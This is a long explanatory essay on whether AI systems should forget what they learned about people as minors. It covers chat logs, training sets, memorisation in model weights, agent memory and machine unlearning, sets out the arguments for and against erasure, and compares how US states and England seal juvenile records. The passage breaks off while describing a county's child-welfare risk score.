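# Should AI systems be made to forget what they learned about people as minors?

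## What AI systems keep from a person's childhood

Childhood data is information about a person that someone created or collected while that person was under 18, whatever the person's age now. It has always existed in school files, medical notes and family photographs. AI systems add transcripts of conversations with chatbots, copies of photographs in the collections that companies use to build AI models, and notes that an assistant keeps about its user from month to month. Whether companies should have to make their systems forget this material is a moral, legal and engineering question. Precedents include the clearing of juvenile criminal records and the right to erasure, which is a legal right to have an organisation delete one's personal data. The engineering matters because removing a chat's effect on a trained model is a very different task from deleting the chat log.

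AI systems are quickly accumulating material from minors. Nearly half of American 9-to-12-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, according to a Common Sense Media survey covered in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). By age 13, the share is nearly three-quarters. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, separately surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two-thirds use chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. One 15-year-old in Texas described repeatedly asking ChatGPT whether a chemistry test would ruin his grades. Other questions are far more sensitive. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) notes that almost one in five adolescents report asking chatbots for mental health advice.

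Robin, a hypothetical fifteen-year-old, tells a chatbot in 2025 about self-harm and an arrest for shoplifting. The same year, an aunt posts photographs of Robin on her public social media account. In 2034, Robin is 24 and applying for jobs. The example ends in the future because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so the oldest people who could have confided in it at fifteen are now about twenty.

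### Four places where childhood data can sit

Robin's chat is first stored as an ordinary file on a company's servers, as are uploaded documents and the aunt's photographs. The company can search, copy or delete these files, but it may choose to keep them for a long time. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of six chatbot developers' privacy policies, found that all six appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. All six also trained on users' chats by default, but their practices on children's data varied.

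A training set, the text or images a company uses to build a model, is also a stored record, and childhood data gets into it in several ways. Meta lists public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its AI features among its sources, and acknowledges that the data may include names. According to a letter from US Senator Markey's office, Meta confirmed in 2023 that it trains on teenagers' conversations with its AI. Training sets also include some children who never typed anything. LAION-5B, a large image dataset, contained pictures of children from Brazil and Australia, many with names, ages and locations attached, according to *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026).

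The weights of a trained model are much harder to search. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists largely of billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. A program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the model, which gives every possible next token a probability. The program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole training set, which for Meta's models generally contains trillions of tokens. After training, the weights stay fixed until somebody trains the model further.

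By then Robin's sentences, if they were in the training set, have turned into many tiny adjustments, mixed in with those from everyone else's text. An engineer can point to the ones and zeros on a disk that make up a particular file. But *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that this is generally impossible for a fact in a model, and even the people who build the models typically do not know where a fact is stored.

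Most of what training leaves behind is general. After "The dog barked at the", a model will rate "cat" as likelier than "moon". Sometimes, though, the weights end up encoding a particular passage, and researchers call this memorisation. Loosely, a model has memorised a training passage when it gives that passage an unusually high probability. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated from the tokens before it:

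P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a passage is fifty tokens long. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, the chance of producing the whole passage is about one in a quadrillion. At 99% per token, the chance is about 60%.

Models memorise some texts much more fully than others. Lemley and Cooper describe prompting Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, with a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. A similar attempt on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced plausible prose that was not Kadrey's but included his characters' names, which the prompt had not supplied. This matters for personal data because a model could hurt Robin by linking a name to a fact, even if it did not reproduce the exact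 wording of the old chat.

Some estimates put the share of training sequences that a model memorises between 0.1% and 10%, but Lemley and Cooper warn that these are averages from particular experiments and vary with the model, the data and the method. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in the training data. A private conversation like Robin's, if it appeared only once, is therefore less likely to be memorised than a novel that people quote all over the web.

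However, nobody could promise Robin that the chat left no trace. Researchers usually detect memorisation by extraction, which means prompting a model until it reproduces training text. If they fail, the passage may still be in the weights, and different prompts might retrieve it. A successful extraction can mislead too. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows this with OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, which was asked to supply the last ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. It succeeded on passages it had never seen about 24% as often as on passages from its training set, because short stretches of text are predictable. Many personal details are no longer than ten tokens, so a chatbot that correctly names somebody's home town may have memorised it or may have guessed.

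Language models do leak personal data. The extraction experiments contradict the claim in *Your right to be forgotten in the age of AI* (Trend, Zhang and Rakotoarivelo, 2023) that language models cannot store specific personal data. Memorisation can expose phone numbers and email addresses from the training data, according to *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). This can happen even when the prompt doesn't contain the original wording. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes details that a model recalls when given the text that preceded them in training from those it recalls when given a cue such as the person's name, which an employer looking into Robin would have.

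Agent memory is the set of notes, summaries and searchable past chats that an AI assistant stores outside the model and reads in later conversations. People often confuse it with training, but the lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that talking to a chatbot almost never changes the model's weights on the spot. Instead, the application saves information about the user and gives the model the relevant pieces along with a new message. In their example, a user asks for dinner suggestions and the system retrieves an old note about a gluten allergy. Robin, at 24, might ask the same assistant for help with a cover letter and get advice influenced by a note about self-harm saved nine years earlier. Unlike information in the weights, such a note is typically kept in storage that the company can search and edit.

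The remaining place holds conclusions that AI systems draw about Robin from other data, such as a risk score, a label or a warning flag. These conclusions can be shared without the data behind them. For example, Meta has announced that it will report to parents on the topics teenagers raise with its chatbot and alert them when teenagers ask about self-harm, according to the Australian news agency AAP. Deleting the chat afterwards would not recall an alert. Conclusions can also be wrong. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy sponge cake for a friend, and the system infers that the user no longer has the allergy. They add that California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so what a system infers about someone can fall under the same rules as what that person typed.

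### Five things that "forgetting" can mean

In everyday use, forgetting means deleting the record: the company erases the chat or the photograph from its storage. This does nothing to a model that has already trained on the file. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority, told Facebook and Instagram users that an objection to AI training works only for future training, because current technology cannot remove the influence of past data from a model. (A company can build a new model without the data, at a price, so the notice is strictly true only of the model that already exists.)

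A sealed record still exists, but most people can't see it and it can't be used for most purposes. Courts seal juvenile files under rules that vary by state. A chatbot company could similarly keep Robin's chat for safety investigators but bar its use in training and agent memory.

Output suppression stops a system from stating information it still holds. Engineers can train the model further to avoid a subject, or add a filter that catches certain answers before the user sees them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, presents suppression as the pragmatic choice because full removal is hard to guarantee. However, a filter has to be able to recognise what it blocks, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a filter for pictures of Spiderman. To stop a chatbot from discussing Robin's arrest, a company might have to keep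 Robin's name on a list of people whose arrests the chatbot must not discuss.

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen data. *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, Shrishak's report for the European Data Protection Board, divides erasure into deleting the training data and deleting its influence on the model. Unlearning is an attempt at the second, either by retraining all or part of the model without the data or by adjusting the existing model to imitate that result. Even if a developer fully removed a person's data, the model could still infer something about that person's health. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a user gives the model the person's address and demographic details, and the model makes the inference from what it learned about similar people.

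Destroying the model deletes its weights, along with whatever they encode about everyone else. Bogen and colleagues think this would likely be an "extreme, over-broad" response to one person's deletion request. Regulators and courts have a stronger case for destroying a model when a company obtained the training data unlawfully.

No single remedy removes childhood data from all four places.

| Meaning of forgetting | Stored records | Model weights | Agent memory | Conclusions about the person |
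|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the record | Removes it | No effect on existing models | Only if the company deletes the notes too | Only if the company deletes them too |
| Sealing | Keeps it, closed to most uses | No effect on existing models | Only if the seal covers the notes | Only if the seal covers them |
| Output suppression | No effect | Hides it, does not remove it | Hides it, does not remove it | Hides them in the system's answers only |
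| Machine unlearning | No effect | Removes it, exactly or approximately | No effect | No effect on those already drawn |
| Destroying the model | No effect | Removes it, with everyone else's data | No effect | No effect on those already drawn |

Removing information from one place can also fail if it remains in another. If a company makes a model unlearn Robin's chat but keeps the log, it may train its next model on the log. The assistant can keep bringing up the arrest if the company deletes the log but keeps a summary in agent memory.

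### Users under 18, and data from when a user was under 18

Companies' promises about children usually concern users who are minors today, and can leave out other data from people's childhoods. *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts* (Evans, 2024) reports that Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, agreed at an Australian Senate hearing in September 2024 that the company had taken every Facebook and Instagram post since 2007 for AI training unless the user had made it private. She said that Meta did not use the accounts of people under 18. "We are using public photos posted by people over 18," she told the senators, in AAP's report. When Senator Tony Sheldon asked about pictures of his own children on his own account, she acknowledged that Meta would take those. She could not say what happened to the old posts of users who were now adults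 but had joined as minors.

That unanswered question affects many people. Someone who joined Facebook at 14 in 2008 was 30 by the time of the hearing, but had written the account's first four years of posts as a child. Lazzaro (2024) pointed out in *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it to* that making the account private would not have helped with material Meta had already used.

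Meta's policy in Europe has the same gap, even though users there have a right to object. When Meta announced AI training on European users' public content, it excluded the accounts of users under 18 but said it could still process information about people who appear in someone else's public image (Fortune, 2025). For adult accounts, the Hamburg notice describes the material as all public information on the profile, including all data from the past. Meta says it uses only content "posted by adult users," but it is unclear whether the user had to be an adult when posting. According to the notice, a user's objection does not cover photographs of them on other people's accounts. They can ask the account holder, who in Robin's case is the aunt, to object or to take the pictures down.

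Children also use adults' accounts. Australia's online safety regulator found that 54% of the country's 8-to-12-year-olds who used social media did so through a parent's or carer's account, according to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*. A company that sorts data by the age on the account will classify those children's data as adult data from the start.

The two groups therefore need different rules, based on different information. To protect users who are minors now, a company has to know each user's current age. To find childhood data, it has to know when each record dates from and when each person in it was born, including people who never had an account. A filter that checks only current age would stop protecting Robin's chat after three years, on Robin's eighteenth birthday.

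## Three answers and the reasons for each

People who agree that AI systems hold a lot of childhood data disagree about what companies should have to do with it. Some favour default erasure, where companies delete a person's childhood data when they turn 18 unless they ask to have it kept. Others favour restricted use, where companies keep the data but stop using it for most purposes, and delete it if the person asks. A third group sees no special duty to forget and would apply the same rules to childhood data as to any other personal data.

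The arguments come mostly from writing about court files, parenting, search engines or social media. Few were made with chatbots in mind, and some apply to AI better than others.

### Erase by default at adulthood

Default erasure would take effect for Robin in 2028. For people who are already adults, the erasure date has passed, so a company would have to go back through old data to comply.

The US Supreme Court famously made the argument from immaturity in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), which ended the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. The Court said that juveniles are more reckless than adults, more exposed to pressure from peers and from surroundings they can't leave, and less settled in character. It cited the researchers Steinberg and Scott, who wrote that only a relatively small proportion of adolescents who experiment with risky or illegal behaviour carry it into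 adulthood. On this view, a record of what somebody did at 15 is weak evidence of what that person is like at 24.

The Court's reasoning also supports a fixed rule over case-by-case judgment. The Court rejected the state's argument that jurors could weigh a defendant's youth for themselves. It said that a brutal crime could overwhelm any argument based on youth, and that even expert psychologists struggle to tell passing immaturity from lasting corruption. The prosecutor had told the jury that Simmons's youth counted against him. An employer who reads about Robin's shoplifting arrest knows less than a jury and has no judge to remind them to allow for age, which is a reason to keep the arrest from employers altogether.

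*Roper* is about punishment, but much childhood data, such as information about Robin's self-harm, has nothing to do with blame. The Court's point that teenagers change still applies, because it means old information about them goes out of date quickly. The Court also conceded that immaturity does not end on an eighteenth birthday. It chose 18 because society already draws the line there for many purposes, and supporters of an erasure date can give the same reason.

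Older arguments for clearing juvenile records are also based on the harm that a label itself does. Labelling theorists such as Frank Tannenbaum and Howard Becker held that society helps create delinquents by treating young people as delinquent. Adrienne Volenick argued in 1975 that expungement should be automatic, and that records would "haunt" a child for as long as a judge could let anyone else read them. Funk (1996), in *A Mere Youthful Indiscretion?*, describes these views at length before arguing against them. A warning flag that an AI system puts on a teenager is also a label, and the teenager may never find out about it.

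A separate reason is consent. Seyed Nasseri, in *From Google Spain to Gen Alpha* (2025), objects that parents, schools, platforms and governments record children who do not understand the long-term consequences, and defends a child's right to escape "a past written without their awareness". That describes the aunt's photographs well, but it fits Robin's chat less well because Robin typed it. Still, almost every American state stops people under 18 from voting, serving on juries or marrying without parental consent, so it would be odd if clicking "agree" at 15 bound Robin for life.

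Adults don't understand what they agree to either, which is a problem for the consent argument. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, the privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum (2011) criticises the notice-and-consent model for assuming that people can understand every relevant fact when they accept a website's terms. If poor consent were enough to require erasure, much adult data would have to be erased too. Supporters of default erasure can answer that children understand even less, and that the law already gives them extra protection for that reason.

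The philosopher Joel Feinberg's argument applies only to children. In 1980 he proposed that children hold some adult rights "in trust". A two-month-old baby cannot walk down a pavement, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate, in advance, the baby's right to walk there. Feinberg called these rights together the child's right to an open future, which requires adults to keep important options open until the child is old enough to choose among them. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that Feinberg's trustee protects these rights partly against the children themselves. Applied to data, the argument would be that a permanent record of Robin's chat could close off jobs before Robin is old enough to want them, and that the fact that Robin typed it does not justify keeping it.

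In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), Millum argues that Feinberg's derivation fails. Children will have autonomy rights when they grow up, but it does not follow that those future rights bind anyone now, because respecting autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides at the time. If Amitabh lets Bailu borrow his pen today, it makes no difference that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. The example of the baby's legs is also misleading, because amputation violates a right to bodily integrity that the baby already has. It also destroys a capacity, whereas most disputes about children concern particular skills and options. In *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that the justified claims made in the name of this right rest on children's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

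One can still defend default erasure against this criticism, since Robin plainly has an interest in getting a job. But a defense based on interests depends on how much harm old records do, which is an empirical question, and on which options erasure takes away, such as rereading the chat at 40.

The broadest argument for forgetting applies to people of any age. In *Delete* (2009), Mayer-Schönberger argues that for most of history people forgot by default and remembered with effort, and that digital storage has reversed this. Blanchette, in a review, divides the book's concerns into power and time. Organisations that hold people's histories gain power over them, and people censor themselves in response. The concern about time is that detailed records of the past make it harder to generalise from experience and act in the present. Mayer-Schönberger proposes giving each piece of information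 an expiry date. He also considers wider use of existing laws that seal or delete certain records, such as those of juvenile crime.

Blanchette objects that digital memory is much less perfect than *Delete* assumes, because drives crash and file formats go out of date. This objection is fair for a family's photo collection but weaker for chats that a company has commercial reasons to maintain. Anyone who cites the book in support of compulsory erasure faces a bigger problem, because Mayer-Schönberger wants users to pick the expiry date. Mayer-Schönberger (2010) wrote in a later essay that people who wish to preserve their online histories should be able to. His argument therefore supports erasure as a default that people can override, which is close to letting them choose in the first place.

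### Restrict use and let the person choose

The main theory behind restricted use is contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum (2004) introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting, such as healthcare, education or friendship. A patient who tells a doctor about symptoms loses no privacy, nor does a tenant who tells a landlord about income. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a later restatement of the theory, rejects any presumption against information flowing.

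Five things describe an information flow: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the conditions for passing it on, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. A change in any of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Court records, for example, used to be kept on paper in courthouses. When officials put them online, strangers could read them from home without asking a clerk, so the flow changed even though the records had always been public.

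The same comparison works for Robin's old note about self-harm when it influences a cover letter. The subject, sender, information and company are the same, but Robin wrote to the chatbot for support and it is now acting as a careers adviser. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this kind of problem "contextual migration". It can violate privacy even when the user shared the information willingly and opted into the memory feature. If the violation lies in the move from one setting to another, the company can fix it by keeping the note out of job applications, without deleting it.

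Keeping the record also preserves memories that the adult may want. Hoyle, Shepherd and colleagues (2020), in *Recordkeeping and the life-long memory and identity needs of care-experienced children*, collected accounts from 21 people in England, aged 18 to 85, who had grown up in care. Many had no relatives to reminisce with, so their social workers' files were the fullest account of their childhoods. For some, the file was the only source for a parent's name or their own ethnicity. One man, Andi, was using heroin by 16 and wanted to understand how his childhood had led to prison.

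People went looking for their care files at moments such as the birth of a child, a change of career or retirement. Few could have predicted at 18 that they would need them. UK law requires organisations to keep a care file for at least 75 years, according to *Towards a human-centred participatory approach to child social care recordkeeping*, which is the opposite of erasing it at adulthood. A right to ask suits both people who want to see their files and people who don't. Of the 21 people in the study by Hoyle and colleagues, 16 had seen their files, one was in the process of doing so and four had decided against it.

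Young adults also value more trivial records. *"Backstalking" the Past* (2016), from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes interviews with 28 people aged 18 to 22. Some found their early Facebook posts embarrassing but generally kept them. One called Facebook "a modern-day time capsule". Lincoln and Robards, in *Editing the project of the self*, studied users in their twenties in Australia and the UK, who edited and reordered the story of their growing up as they scrolled back through it. Deletion at 18 would have removed the material before they could decide what to do with it.

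Keeping records may be less attractive for chatbots than these studies suggest. Teenagers wrote their Facebook posts for friends to see, so how people feel about those posts is a poor guide to how they will feel about secrets they typed to a machine. A person often has no substitute for their care file, whereas Robin could download the chat before the company deleted it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reviews research finding that users of ChatGPT's memory feature value being remembered, but feel a strain on their privacy and only partly understand what the system stores.

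Critics also doubt that anyone can apply contextual integrity to a machine that people use for so many purposes. A doctor's surgery has familiar norms, but people may use the same chat window as a tutor, a diary and a careers adviser. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls the theory "a distant ideal" for such systems, in part because attempts to build it into software tend to fix the norms in advance, using legal codes, surveys or the researchers' own judgment. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu complain in *Position* (2025) that research on language models often leaves the context undefined and uses a list of private data types instead of real norms.

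A company could avoid some of these difficulties with a cruder rule that bars everything a user said before turning 18 from training and agent memory. It wouldn't have to work out which context each remark belonged to, but the assistant would lose harmless notes, such as one about an allergy, along with painful ones.

Leaving the choice to the person works only if they know there is something to choose. Nissenbaum's criticism of notice and consent therefore also applies to a right to ask. Robin may have forgotten the chat by 24, and may never have known about a risk score. Closed records can also leak. In a 1967 case that Funk quotes, the Supreme Court called the secrecy of juvenile proceedings "more rhetoric than reality", since many courts routinely gave information to the FBI and the military, and on request even to private employers. Supporters of restricted use can partly answer these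 objections by making the restriction automatic, so that the person has to act only to delete the record or reopen it. This still depends on the company to keep it closed.

### No special duty to forget

Opponents of a special duty have several independent arguments. Funk argues from accuracy and public safety. In his view, society should worry about the stigma of a juvenile record only when it leads people to misjudge someone who has since reformed. If the person is still committing crimes, the record is a fair description, and protecting the public matters more than protecting the offender's reputation. Expungement takes true information away from police, judges and employers.

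Expunging juvenile records can also hurt people who have clean records. Suppose two adults come before a court for burglary, one with several expunged juvenile offences and the other with none. The judge sees both as first-time offenders. Funk contends that genuine first offenders may receive disproportionately harsh sentences as a result.

Funk wrote in 1996, expecting a rise in violent crime by juveniles to push up crime in general. Instead, juvenile violence in the United States fell from the mid-1990s. He conceded that an isolated, nonviolent incident "may well be a prime candidate for expungement", which would cover Robin's shoplifting. He mainly objected to expunging the records of repeat offenders, because he believed that a record of repeated delinquency reliably predicts adult crime. The best reply to him is the Supreme Court's doubts about whether experts can identify the teenagers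 who will not change, although the Court was considering a single crime and an irreversible penalty.

Even if Funk is right about court files, his argument is much weaker for chatbots. A court file records the outcome of a legal process, while a note in an assistant's memory may rest on a joke, a lie, a mistaken inference or a younger sibling's use of the account. An employer who learned of Robin's arrest from such a note would not know whether the police had dropped the matter the next day.

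Free expression and the historical record matter when forgetting would extend to published material. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled on a complaint from Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man. Searches for his name returned a newspaper item about the forced sale of his property over tax debts. The court held that people may ask a search engine to remove results that are inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public's interest in access is stronger. Seyed Nasseri reports that American courts are sceptical because they think limits on public information may conflict with the First Amendment. A biographer could reasonably object if an AI system had to forget everything a future president said in public at 17.

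Some enthusiasts would keep nearly everything. Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, spent years recording his own life digitally and predicted that universal recording would improve people's health, learning and work. Blanchette reviewed Bell's book *Total Recall* together with *Delete* and noted that Bell conceded little to opposing arguments. Bell did admit that people's recorded memories might be used as evidence against them in court.

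One reply to the free-expression objection is that remembering can silence people too. In *Useful Void* (2007), Mayer-Schönberger proposed making software forget by default. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Teaching Computers How to Forget*, he warned that fear of how others will read our words years later "may prompt us to speak less freely and openly". A teenager who expects a chatbot to remember everything might not ask it about self-harm. The objection is also much stronger for a public post than for Robin's chat, which was private from the start. A rule could cover private conversations and leave published material to the kind of balancing the European court described.

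Erasure may also destroy evidence that a child will need later. *Child Social-Care Recording and the Information Rights of Care-Experienced People* reports that the public inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales emphasised how important records are throughout the lives of people who were in care. Research around similar inquiries in Australia and Scotland highlighted how much records matter to campaigns for reparative justice. If an adult had groomed Robin online, the chat in which Robin described it might be the only account from the time. If Robin had hurt another child, that child might need the record, and Robin would have a motive to delete it.

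Sealing the record, with an exception for victims and courts, would meet most of the need for evidence. That need is therefore a good reason to restrict the record's use rather than erase it, but it doesn't justify a company training on the chat or drawing on it for a cover letter.

The remaining objection is that companies cannot treat childhood data differently without finding out who was a child. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, opposes age checks for all chatbot users and calls forcing companies to collect more personal information a "backwards approach" to protecting children. Ambrose instead proposes an opt-in "child flag". A parent sets a child's age once on a phone or computer, and the device signals to apps and websites that the user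 is underage.

Ambrose is concerned with chatbot safety, but the flag would also suit a rule on childhood data. A company could mark a minor's chats as they are written and find them years later without asking anyone's age. That would work fairly well for people who are minors now, if their parents switch the flag on. The objection still holds for adults whose childhood data is already stored without a mark, and for photographs of Robin on the aunt's account, because the flag does nothing for those records.

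### Where the answers part

The most basic dispute is whether hiding a childhood record reduces harm. Labelling theorists predict that people do better once their record is hidden, while Funk predicts that hiding it leaves courts, employers and the public worse off. Studies of people whose criminal records the state has cleared can test part of this dispute. If clearing the records made little difference to their lives, the case for default erasure would be much weaker, although the argument from consent would be unaffected.

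It is also unclear whether companies can find childhood data without more surveillance. Default erasure would require the most work, since companies would have to identify everyone's childhood data, including that of people who never complained. Software that guesses ages might help, but it makes mistakes. A right to ask would require far less work, because the person asking can supply a date of birth and identify the account. An automatic restriction on old chats would require more work than a right to ask but less than default erasure.

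People also disagree about whether anyone can show that a model has forgotten. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad warn in *Forget Me Not?* (2026) that traces of a person can survive even when unlearning meets its technical goal. Kolpakov reports in *The AI right to unlearn* that researchers have not agreed on a test for successful erasure, despite efforts such as a 2023 competition on machine unlearning. This is the biggest problem for supporters of default erasure, who want the data gone. Hutson and colleagues are closer to restricted use, since they recommend unlearning as a partial remedy alongside limits on what data companies collect and how they use it.

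People also disagree about who decides. Feinberg's trustee can overrule the child for the sake of the future adult, but parents are poorly suited to be trustees when they are the ones posting the photographs. The CHATBOT Act, introduced by US Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz in April 2026, would let parents adjust their children's privacy settings. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the bill imposes a one-size-fits-all mandate. Supporters of default erasure and of restricted use both give the child the final say on reaching adulthood, and differ mainly over what happens if that person does nothing. Default erasure would delete Robin's chat at 18, and restricted use would keep it closed. If the company had no special duty, it could keep using the chat as far as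 ordinary privacy law allowed.

Finally, the answers differ in what is lost and who loses it. Deletion can deprive care leavers of their history, victims of their evidence, and researchers of data for studying childhood. Keeping the record leaves Robin exposed to a breach, a change of company policy, or a new owner. A company can reopen a sealed file if sealing it was a mistake, but it cannot restore a file after deleting every copy.

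## How juvenile records are sealed and what sealing misses

For generations, American states have chosen between sealing juvenile records and destroying them. Juvenile courts were the first courts to expunge records, on the premise that children should be able to outgrow their mistakes. *The Juvenile Record Myth* (Radice, 2018) compared the law in all fifty states and showed that juvenile records do not all disappear at 18, though many people believe they do.

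Radice imagines three teenagers who plead guilty at 15 to possessing marijuana on school grounds, then complete the same treatment and probation. At 18 they apply to college, and the application asks about past misdemeanors. The one from Rhode Island can answer no, because the state sealed her record automatically when she turned 18. The one from Idaho has to answer yes, and anyone can find her case on a state website. The one from Virginia isn't sure how to answer, because her record is confidential but the state won't expunge it until she is 21.

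### What is in the record and who can see it

Eve Rips (2023), a law professor, explains in *Off the Record* that a juvenile record is a set of files held by several agencies. The police keep a rap sheet, a timeline of a person's arrests, charges and sentences, and this information generally goes into a central state database. The court's own file can include medical and psychological reports. Probation officers add drug tests, risk assessments and detailed accounts of the child's life. Schools can often see otherwise confidential records, and school counsellors sometimes pass the information on to colleges.

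The public can see some juvenile records before a state clears them. Radice found that almost all states allow some public access and that some publish juvenile records online. Radice also cites a 2014 count that found only nine states gave the public no access. Well into adulthood, a juvenile record can make it harder to get a job, a home, a place in the military or a licence to work in a regulated occupation.

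### How a state clears a record

A juvenile record must first be eligible for sealing. Many states exclude felonies and sex offences, and many make people wait. Kentucky requires at least two years after court supervision ends, and Oregon requires five.

For at least some records, most states with juvenile expungement laws require the person to file a petition, and few eligible people do. Many states require courts to tell people that they qualify, but the timing and content of the notice vary.

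A growing number of states clear some records automatically. Washington expunges records of completed diversion agreements, which keep a child out of court, within 90 days of the person's eighteenth birthday if the person owes no compensation. Florida can clear less serious charges when a person turns 21. Illinois expunges most juvenile misdemeanor arrests after one year. If Robin had lived there, the state would probably have expunged the shoplifting arrest in 2026, eight years before Robin's job search.

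The order must then reach every agency that holds part of the record. Oregon gives each agency 21 days to comply. What the agency must do depends on the state, and states define "expunge" differently. Ohio defines it as destroying a record so that nobody can ever retrieve it, while Utah defines it as sealing the record or otherwise restricting access. Rips sorted the states by what their laws required as of 2022, and Radice's three teenagers live in states from three different groups.

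| What state law did | Number of states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required agencies to destroy at least part of some juvenile records | 20 | Virginia |
| Provided for "expungement" but kept the records | 12 | Idaho |
| Sealed records without expunging them | 13 | Rhode Island |
| Did not clearly specify what happens to the records | 5 | Oregon |

Radice wrote that no state completely seals or expunges juvenile records. This is consistent with the count of twenty states in the first row, because Rips includes any state that destroys some part of a record in some cases.

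Finally, states set rules on what people may say about their records afterwards. Many states protect people from a perjury charge if they deny an expunged record. In some, such as North Carolina, the protection covers only perjury. Kentucky lets people tell anyone who asks that no record exists. New Hampshire and at least four other states also restrict what employers and others may ask. Radice considers these rules crucial, because an honest applicant may otherwise answer yes to a broad question and reveal a sealed record.

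The law on hiring has changed since Radice wrote. Radice counted 29 states that had removed criminal-history questions from applications for public jobs, and nine that had banned them for private jobs. *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (2026) finds that 37 states and more than 150 cities and counties now have some law against hiring discrimination based on background checks. Only some of these laws stop employers from using juvenile records.

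England and Wales rely much less on destroying records. Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, most convictions become "spent" after a set period, which is often shorter for people convicted as children. For most jobs, the person can then lawfully answer no when an employer asks about convictions. The police still keep the record, normally until the person's hundredth birthday. Employers in sensitive fields such as childcare can see more, but official checks stopped automatically revealing childhood cautions in 2020. A similar approach for AI would restrict how systems use what they learned about people as minors, without making them forget it.

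### What escapes the order

Some expungement laws deliberately preserve information. Delaware lets police keep photographs and fingerprints from an expunged case for use in investigations. North Carolina's court administrators may keep a list of people whose records the state has expunged, so that judges can check whether a defendant has already had an expungement.

Other copies survive because the sealing order never reaches the people who hold them. Background-check companies collect court records and sell reports to employers and landlords. If a company copied a record while it was public and never checked it again, its report can still include the case after the court has sealed it. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires these companies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, but somebody still has to notice the error. *Future Interrupted*,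 a 2016 policy paper from Juvenile Law Center, a legal advocacy group for children, warned that background checks can disclose inaccurate or confidential juvenile information. Riya Shah, who co-wrote the paper, says that more than 90% of employers run background checks.

A background check that still shows a sealed record can do more harm than a record that was never sealed. In *Juvenile Records Negatively Impact Mock‐Hiring Decisions* (2026), 1,054 participants each decided whether to hire a hypothetical adult applicant. The researchers varied what the applicant disclosed and what the background check showed. Juvenile records hurt applicants' chances, especially when the check did not match what the applicant had disclosed. The results did not support the researchers' expectation that the effects would be worse for Black applicants. The researchers warn that inconsistent sealing can backfire.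 An applicant who relies on a sealing law and denies having a record may look dishonest if the record appears on the check.

People in the experiment judged an application on paper, and they may act differently when they have a real job to fill. Wagner (2025), in *A Brighter Future Lies Ahead*, tested both situations. Hiring managers who assessed a hypothetical applicant penalised a juvenile record on the background check. Wagner then audited responses to job applications and found response rates of 8% to 14%, which did not differ significantly by how the applicant disclosed the record. Employers often reply to an application before they run a background check, so the audit doesn't refute the finding about mismatches, but the size of the effect in real hiring remains uncertain.

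A court can order a state agency to seal its files, but the First Amendment generally protects newspapers that publish true information they obtained lawfully. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that West Virginia could not punish newspapers for naming a 14-year-old accused of killing a classmate. Reporters had learned the name by asking people at the scene. An article like that can stay online after a court seals the case, and an AI company can add it to a training set.

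### A parent's childhood record in a risk score

A record can also affect a calculation decades later. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of suspected child neglect to investigate. For each child, a statistical model estimates the chance that a court will order the child removed from home within two years, and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. Staff use the highest score in the household. If it is 18 or more, the default is generally to investigate, although a supervisor can overrule this.

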